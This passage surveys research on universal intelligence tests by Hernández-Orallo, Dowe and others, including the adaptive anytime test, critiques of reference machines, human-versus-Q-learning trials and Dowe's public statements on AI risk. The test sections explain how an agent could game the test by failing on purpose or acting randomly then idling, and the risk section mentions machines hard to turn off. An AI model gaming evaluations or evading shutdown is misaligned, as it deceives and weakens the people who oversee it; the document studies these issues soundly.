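A robot that looked for the white ball would score 1 every time, but the robot that always presses button 1 scores half that without looking at anything. Balance sets the score of random play at zero but doesn't prevent a fixed habit from scoring well by luck, so the test has to rely on a variety of environments that reward different habits.

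### Counting time

Legg and Hutter left speed out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because a program that blindly tries every possibility would then count as intelligent. In their test, the agent has a fixed period of physical time in each environment and can act as often as it is able to.

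This lets an agent cheat by acting quickly at random until its average happens to be positive and then doing nothing for the rest of the period, which guarantees a positive score even in a balanced environment. To prevent this, the test counts only the earliest of the agent's actions, and the fraction it counts equals the share of the period that had passed when the agent last acted. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the period and then stops, only the first five count.

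A test with fixed settings would still need a compromise. Many short tasks give a slow agent no chance to learn, while a few long ones waste the time of an agent that can only manage easy tasks. The best settings depend on the examinee, and the examiner may know nothing about it. Psychologists solve a similar problem with computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the previous answers, but they get the difficulty of the questions from earlier examinees' results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead calculated the difficulty of the tasks, as in the C-test.

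### The algorithm

The test keeps track of a complexity level ξ and a time allowance τ. It runs as follows:

1. Set the score to 0, τ to one microsecond and ξ to 1, and start an empty list of used environments.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that is not on the list and has a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If there are none left, add 1 to ξ and look again.
3. Let the agent interact with the environment until τ runs out, and work out its average reward.
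4. Add that reward to the score.
5. Change ξ to ξ + ξ · reward/2.
6. Change τ to τ + τ/2.
7. Put the environment on the list and, if there is time left, return to step 2.
8. When the test stops, divide the score by the number of environments used.

The paper compares this to a random collection of video games in which players start with short turns on easy games, and those who do well get longer turns on harder ones. Step 2 never repeats an environment, so an agent can't gain by memorising one.

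Step 5 is meant to stop agents from failing on purpose. If ξ went up by one after a success and down by one after a failure, an agent could score nearly 1 on an easy task and then −0.01 on the next one to get back to the easy level. It would average about 0.5 without attempting anything hard. Under the actual rule, a score of 1 raises ξ by half, for example from 4 to 6, and the agent needs a score of −2/3 to bring it back to 4. The two scores average 1/6. An agent can do somewhat better, averaging about 0.26, by mixing scores of 1 and −1 in the right proportion. The rule therefore greatly reduces the gain from failing on purpose but doesn't eliminate it.

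A weakness of the design is that ξ doesn't enter the final score, so an agent that averages 0.3 on hard environments gets the same result as one that averages 0.3 on easy ones. ξ can't serve as the score either, because even a random agent will eventually reach any level by using up the environments below it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that complex environments contain many simple patterns, so an agent's average there sums up its performance at all lower levels and should settle at a stable value. They presented this as a hypothesis and noted in their slides that the score's convergence still has to be shown, by theory or experiment.

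### A ten-minute run

The paper does not specify how long a test of a human would have to last. It has no worked example, but the timing can be calculated from steps 1 and 6. The first n environments take 2(1.5ⁿ − 1) microseconds in total, so a ten-minute test completes 48 environments and ends during the 49th. Each of the first 35 lasts less than a second, and together they take less than three seconds.

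A person can do almost nothing in these 35 environments, so they score about zero in each. Someone who got a perfect 1 in each of the other 13 would finish with 13/48, or about 0.27. A program with the same skill that was fast enough to act from the start could finish close to 1. The eight longest environments take up 96% of the time used but count for only a sixth of the score. The first 35 also use up easy environments. If only about 16 environments have a complexity of 4 or less, all of them will have passed before the person can press a button.

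Running the test longer helps very slowly, because each new environment takes 50% longer than the one before. The test would have to run for about 49 days before it had as many environments lasting more than a second as shorter ones.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that an examiner who knows something about the examinee can easily change the starting values. If τ starts at one second, a person completes 14 environments in a ten-minute test and has time to act in all of them. But the examiner then has to know in advance how fast the examinee is, which a universal test was supposed to make unnecessary. A person who starts at one second and a program that starts at one microsecond also take different tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves reject setting a test's complexity and time beforehand to suit the subject, because the results would not be comparable.

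The paper also offers a version that ignores speed and replaces τ with a number of steps, starting at one. The first few environments are then too short to learn from, but this affects every agent equally. The paper recommends giving both versions to an unknown agent. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is intelligent but slow. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) later gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow means of output should not lead anyone to deny his intelligence. The version that counts steps seems better for comparing people with machines, even though the argument against exhaustive search no longer applies and testing a slow agent can take very long.

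### The choice of reference machine

None of these repairs removes the reference machine, and critics had already shown how much the measure depends on it. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, took an arbitrary environment and constructed a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. Every other environment needs a program that starts with a long row of zeros, so the chosen environment has half of all the possible weight and the rest have almost none between them. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's intelligence is practically its performance in that one environment.

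Hibbard proposed a minimum size for environments, so that no small group of them could dominate. He also questioned the use of Ockham's razor. He argued that short programs make better answers, but the programs in a test are the questions, and longer ones are harder and should perhaps count for more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected that it isn't clear where to set the minimum, that a test without simple environments can't measure agents of low ability, and that large environments take longer to give a reliable result. Their adaptive test starts with simple environments and moves on to more complex ones if the agent does well.

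Weighting all environments equally would not avoid the problem. Hibbard considered environments with a fixed number of states that never return to the same state, and proved that if all of them count equally, every agent gets the same score. In such a collection the past contains no information about the future, so agents have nothing to learn. A useful test therefore has to favour environments with some regularity, and someone has to choose which kind of regularity to favour.

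The most damaging result came from Leike and Hutter, the second of whom had co-written the definition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. On a suitable machine, this environment has a very high weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy unless its prospects are already close to zero, so it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

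AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum on universal intelligence if the measure uses a different universal machine from AIXI's own, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", and they knew of no natural universal machine that would settle which one to use. Restricting the choice to machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard one still requires someone to choose the standard.

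In prediction, the problem affects only short sequences, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that prefixing them with prior knowledge largely removes it. A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of its guess, so the data gradually correct a bad starting point. An agent that never tries an action doesn't see its result, so it doesn't get this correction.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test excludes Leike and Hutter's environment, because a permanent reward of zero is not reward-sensitive. But it allows a slightly different environment, in which button 1 gives a reward of 1 until the agent first presses one of two other buttons, which gives −1/2. From then on, button 1 gives 0.01, button 2 gives −0.01 and button 3 gives 0. Random play has an expected reward of 0 at every step, and the agent's choices always affect its reward. Yet an agent that presses button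 1 forever averages 1, while one that tries anything else ends up with an average near zero.

The rule against repeats gives better protection, because Hibbard's favoured environment would supply only one of the 48 scores in the ten-minute run. To rig the test, someone would need a machine on which dozens of such environments have short programs. Such a machine is possible but unlikely to arise by accident, so the extreme results are less of a threat to the anytime test than to the definition.

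Two reasonable machines can still give more weight to different environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that one resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built on lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. For their own test they used a tiny language with eight basic symbols and, following the 2010 paper, set the score for random play at zero. They reported that their agents' scores were sensible. But they tested the agents with only one machine, so the results don't show that another equally reasonable machine would rank them in the same order.

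### Reward as a measure of intelligence

Even with an agreed machine, it is debatable whether average reward amounts to intelligence. Legg and Hutter described a case in which a less intelligent player can do better. A man points to one banknote after another and hands over each one if the player says yes. At the thirteenth note, he will shoot anyone who says yes. An intelligent player has learned to say yes by then and dies, while one who is not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter replied that a measure should reward good reasoning on average, even if it sometimes fails. Luck can affect the result more in a test with 48 environments, most of them very short, than in an infinite sum.

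Complexity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that a complex environment can be easy, for instance if its hard part lies behind one exact sequence of actions that an agent will almost never try. They held that a simple environment must be easy, but some are hard. A short, fast program can multiply two large prime numbers and reward the agent for finding them from the product. Its Ktmax would be modest, although factoring such numbers is very hard for conventional computers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe come close to this point when they note that Go has simpler rules than chess but becomes more elaborate the more one plays, and that learning the rules differs from playing perfectly.

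Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves identify the most serious gap in the test. A randomly generated environment has almost no chance of containing other intelligent agents, because a program that produced them would be extremely long, but animals and people evolved among competitors and partners. The paper cites an experiment in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world but the children were better at dealing with others. If that is right, randomly generated environments leave out the ability that most clearly distinguishes humans from other apes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested first testing agents alone and then putting agents of similar ability into the environments to compete or cooperate.

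## Trials, wider theory and statements on AI risk since 2011

In 2011 Dowe and his colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same test, and the people did no better than the program. Much of Dowe's later work on intelligence deals with factors the test left out, especially the presence of other agents.

### People against Q-learning

Javier Insa-Cabrera, a research assistant on the anYnt project, built a prototype based on the 2010 design. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), he set two conditions for success: a standard AI algorithm should get scores that make sense, and the gap between its scores and people's should match the real gap in intelligence. He, Dowe and three colleagues reported the comparison between people and the algorithm in "Comparing Humans and AI Agents", at a conference in California that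 August.

The algorithm was Q-learning, which dates from 1989. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. After each step it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward the program has just received and s′ is its current situation. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the entry, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. In this simple form, the program does not apply what it learns about one situation to similar ones.

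Legg and Veness describe the environments as having three, six or nine states with random connections between them. The states that gave rewards and punishments changed along a fixed, random path. To estimate an environment's complexity, the team compressed a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program. People and Q-learning did the same exercises, but people saw them as graphics.

The prototype failed the thesis's second condition because people did no better than Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The environments' small size may also have helped the program. If a situation consists of the subject's position, the rewarding state and a different punishing state, there are 18 situations with three states and 648 with nine. A program can fill in a table of that size by trial and error, whereas a person has to remember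 what happened or find the pattern.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo listed several possible explanations in 2013. The prototype didn't adapt to the subject as the 2010 test was supposed to, its patterns were simple, it had no noise, and it didn't test social behaviour. They concluded that the prototype might still be universal, in the sense that anyone could take it, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly". One trial can't show which explanation is right, and this one didn't test the adaptive algorithm of 2010.

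Their conclusion also creates a problem for the theory. If intelligence is just average reward over some set of environments, then Q-learning was as intelligent as the people over this set, and there is nothing to explain. Dowe and his colleagues instead assumed that people are more intelligent and blamed the test. This is sensible, but it means they checked the test against a case where they already knew the answer. In the same 2013 paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticised other tests for not being derived from a formal definition of intelligence, but the trial suggests that a formal definition needs this kind of checking too.

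### A separate test by Legg and Veness

Shane Legg and Joel Veness presented their own approximation of universal intelligence later in 2011, at a conference that Monash hosted in memory of Ray Solomonoff. They called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. To get an environment, they generated random symbols until these formed a complete program. They then averaged an agent's reward over N programs:

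$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Legg and Veness left out the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula because random sampling already produces short programs more often. Sampling also avoids calculating complexity. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had meant running over two trillion programs. The drawback is that they knew the length of only one program for each environment, and a shorter one might exist.

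They tested only artificial agents. In runs of 100,000 steps, an agent that acted at random scored zero. One that tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations scored higher, and three versions of Q-learning scored higher still. A computable approximation of AIXI scored highest, as they had expected, although it learned slowly and lost its advantage in shorter runs. The results were much the same when they altered the reference machine slightly, such as by using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5.

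The two trials are compatible. Legg and Veness ranked programs of broadly similar design, while the anYnt team tried the harder task of putting people and a program on one scale. Legg and Veness's test would be impractical for people. At one action per second, a run of 100,000 steps takes almost 28 hours, and they sampled 10,000 programs for most agents.

### Environments that contain other agents

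In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted that a randomly generated environment will almost never contain another intelligent agent. They addressed this in a 2011 paper with the anYnt team by introducing the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. The team describes it as a more realistic prior for building environments and tests. It weights an environment by how likely it is to arise where agents evolve and interact. Agents that do well survive and become part of the environment later agents must succeed in, so environments with capable agents are no longer extremely rare.

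Nobody can calculate this distribution, so the team suggested building tests in stages. Agents that have reached a known level at one stage serve as opponents or partners at the next. This is a practical way to raise the difficulty, but the scale still depends on the agents and rules the designer starts with, a choice similar to that of a reference machine. A population can also become good at exploiting its own members' habits without getting better at anything else.

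In two 2012 papers with Bill Hibbard, Dowe discussed Turing tests in which Turing machines take the place of the people. One of the simplest interactions of this kind is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The game has the same structure as Dowe's elusive model paradox.

Two-part compression is useful for communication in a way that it isn't for a solitary agent, as Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das discussed in their 2011 paper on social environments. An agent on its own can act on a weighted average of many hypotheses, but to tell another agent what it has learned, it helps to have one hypothesis to state. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, stating the bias takes 5 bits in the code used earlier. Someone who knows the bias can encode later tosses at about 0.72 bits each instead of 1, which saves more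 than those 5 bits after 18 tosses.

Dowe also supervised work on groups of agents by his doctoral student Nader Chmait, who published studies of them with Dowe, David Green and Yuan-Fang Li from 2015. Chmait's *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2017) took an information-theoretic approach to measuring and comparing such groups. A main result is that a group of less intelligent agents can sometimes outperform a single more intelligent one, according to *Quantifying superintelligence*, Monash University's description of a student project that Dowe supervises.

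A group that votes can outperform a single agent that is more accurate than any of its members. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, which beats a single agent that is right 75% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. An examiner therefore can't calculate a group's score from its members' scores alone and has to test the group itself.

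### Universal psychometrics and the problem of interfaces

In a 2012 technical report, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and María-Victoria Hernández-Lloreda named the wider programme universal psychometrics, and their journal article on it followed in 2014. Universal psychometrics measures cognitive abilities in what they called the machine kingdom, which includes humans, animals, computers, and groups or hybrids of these. Intelligence is one of several such abilities. For each ability, the examiner defines a set of tasks with calculated difficulties and records how a subject's success changes as the tasks get harder. Whereas "psychometric AI" gives machines human IQ tests, an examiner in universal psychometrics starts with an abstract task and then decides how to present it to a given subject.

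Dowe and Hernández-Orallo examined that last step in "How universal can an intelligence test be?", a 2014 journal article. In a universal test, the task has to stay the same while the interface changes. A row of characters may suit a program, but a person will usually do far better with a picture of the same information. Doctors thought Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Before that, nobody had been using a channel through which she could show her abilities.

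A fair interface must neither add information nor hide it. Requiring a bijection, so that each state of the task corresponds to exactly one display and each display to one state, isn't enough to ensure this. Enciphering a letter series is a bijection, but it makes the series unreadable without the key. A bijection can also make the task too easy. If each letter after the first is shown as its distance from the letter before, the series a, d, g, j becomes a, 3, 3, 3. No information has been added, but most of the task has already been solved. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognised that the difficulty of the conversion matters and that an interface needs further constraints, but they didn't work out a complete set.

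They then narrowed the problem to one channel, such as a screen, and asked how to choose its resolution and timing. Two kinds of time matter: how long the subject can see the information and how long it has to respond. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of nine numerals shown for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to recall even one at that speed. If θ stands for a choice of timing and resolution, their universal score for an agent π amounts to

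$$U(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\, S_{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here S is the score that the agent would approach under configuration θ if the test ran forever. In principle the examiner tries every configuration and keeps the best result, but in practice the examiner has to search for a good one. If a subject does badly, the examiner can try an easier task or change the configuration.

A search can show that a subject has an ability but never that it lacks one, because there is always another configuration to try. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore expected universal tests to underestimate intelligence. With short tests, however, picking the best result can overestimate it. If an agent acts at random, so that its true score is 0, and each short test has a standard error of 0.1, the best of 1,000 independent tests will be about 0.32 by chance. The formula avoids this only because it lets every test run forever.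 In practice, an examiner could retest the subject on new tasks under the winning configuration, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did mention double-checking once the conditions are fixed.

The search gets harder as the examiner knows less, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguished five levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the examiner knows everything needed to give the test. At the second, the examiner doesn't know the right timing and resolution. At the higher levels the examiner also doesn't know the channel, then what the agent finds rewarding, and finally whether there is an agent at all. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is close to the last case. They suggested that a meaningful signal should be neither as regular as a pulsar nor as complex as noise, and that MML could help to interpret it. The method would work best on signals from senders who want to be understood, because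 an efficiently compressed message looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

They concluded that a test that works in reasonable time for all possible agents in the physical world is "just a theoretical idea". They were more hopeful about restricted settings such as games and social networks. This is a considerable retreat from the 2010 aim of testing any agent at any speed. It also fits the earlier difficulty with the ten-minute run, where a person needs a different starting speed from a program.

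### Actual and potential abilities

A long search for the right interface can also change the agent being tested, because weeks of practice may teach it the ability that the examiner is trying to measure. In "On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom" (2013), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had distinguished actual abilities, which a subject has now, from potential abilities, which it could acquire. For example, most newborns have the potential ability to solve equations, though none can do it yet.

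A universal Turing machine with no program does nothing intelligent, but with the right input it can imitate any other machine, including a very intelligent one. If there is no limit on training, all universal machines therefore have the same potential, and measuring it cannot distinguish between them. A useful measure has to account for how quickly and reliably a machine acquires an ability under plausible conditions, so it depends on which conditions one counts as plausible.

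Input can also destroy a machine's potential, for example by making it ignore all later input. Wallace had asked how likely a universal machine is to remain universal when given random input, and George Barmpalias and Dowe studied this probability in 2012.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out a simple remedy for tests of software, which is to restore the agent to its original state before each task. Nobody can do this with a child or a chimpanzee, so a long test of a living subject will mix the two kinds of ability.

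### Influence on AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Hernández-Orallo has most clearly continued Dowe's line of work. His 2026 version of the C-test again measures difficulty partly in bits. In 2025, he and a large group led by Lexin Zhou published general scales for evaluating AI. They used 18 rubrics to rate how much each question demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These measurements helped predict which new questions a model would answer correctly.

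Universal psychometrics had the same basic plan as the 2025 general scales, with separate abilities and a curve of success against difficulty. But the plan also owes a lot to ordinary psychometrics, and Dowe was not an author of the 2025 work. The main change is that a language model now rates difficulty using rubrics written in plain language, so program length plays no part.

Legg and Veness, who were outside the anYnt group, credited Hernández-Orallo and Dowe with the idea that random play should score zero, and said they had drawn on the 2010 paper at other points. This shows an effect on research in 2011, which is much less than an effect on how companies test their models today.

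Other similarities are weaker evidence. Evaluators now often try several prompts and tools to find a language model's best performance, much as the universal score takes the maximum over configurations. They have an obvious practical reason, since the same model can succeed with one prompt and fail with another. Pachocki's use of perplexity also resembles Dowe's interest in compression, but the link between prediction and code length goes back to Shannon.

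### Public statements on AI risk

Dowe's views on AI risk draw heavily on Solomonoff (1926–2009). Solomonoff's memorial conference took place in Melbourne from November 30 to December 2, 2011, and Dowe wrote a 36-page introduction to the proceedings, which Springer published in 2013. Solomonoff had warned in 1967 that very intelligent machines would pose serious dangers, although he saw no prospect of such machines in the near future. He expected the change to be sudden. Researchers would have no practical experience with serious machine intelligence, and then "a month or so later, we will have a very intelligent machine".

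Dowe quoted this warning in December 2014, after Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, published in The Conversation, Dowe wrote that he shared Hawking's and Solomonoff's concerns about faster and more intelligent machines. He also mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil as one of many who see benefits, and left open who would turn out to be right.

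His own argument was mostly about delegation. People hand tasks to machines to save time and money or to improve accuracy, and these tasks already included air traffic control and guided missiles. Even without hackers, faults in large systems can be hard to find and can do great damage. His examples were power failures caused by computer error and the 1987 stock market crash, which some people blame largely on computer trading. He could imagine systems so fast, with such small components, that they would be "hard to remedy and even hard to turn off". In one scenario, software misrecognises speech, another program translates it badly, and a machine's instructions are corrupted as a result.

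This argument doesn't require a machine that is more intelligent than people or wants to take over, so it holds even if Solomonoff was wrong about a sudden change. The history of language models so far suggests he was, since researchers have had years of experience with successively more capable systems. But Dowe's examples show only that failures happen, not how one would end humanity, and he gave no probability or date. He asked for public discussion soon, and suggested that scriptwriters and AI researchers work out possible scenarios together.

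He discussed the subject again on Queensland radio two days after the article appeared. In January 2015 he joined an ABC radio panel in Melbourne on whether robots would take people's jobs. The links mentioned in the programme included Solomonoff's 1967 report. In his publication list, Dowe directs readers to the report's warning about such machines and how unprepared people would be for them. His author profile at The Conversation lists the effects of automation on employment and society among his research areas.

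That November, The Conversation put readers' questions to nine experts, including Dowe. *Everything you wanted to know about artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Dowe and colleagues, 2015) covered jobs, armed robots, superintelligence and the long-term future. Toby Walsh called human-like AI "100% plausible", but Kevin Korb, a colleague of Dowe's at Monash, saw little or no evidence that it was coming soon. Dowe notes on his publication list that his contributions were "substantially edited", so the published answers are a poor guide to his exact views.

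Dowe's latest known statement is the description of the student project on superintelligence. Monash University gives no date for it, but it calls Geoffrey Hinton a Nobel laureate, so it dates from October 2024 or later. It cites Hinton's remark that anyone who wonders what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". It adds that some people believe humans will be able to keep control, while others might feel that humans have effectively lost it already. Dowe doesn't say which view he holds.

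The project would simulate humans and computers, varying how much the humans cooperate. It would examine how far people can extend their intelligence with machines while remaining certain of control, and how much further they could go if they accepted a high, stated probability of control instead. The answers will depend heavily on how the simulated humans and machines behave. Chmait's result about groups could favour either side, because both people and machines may do better by cooperating.
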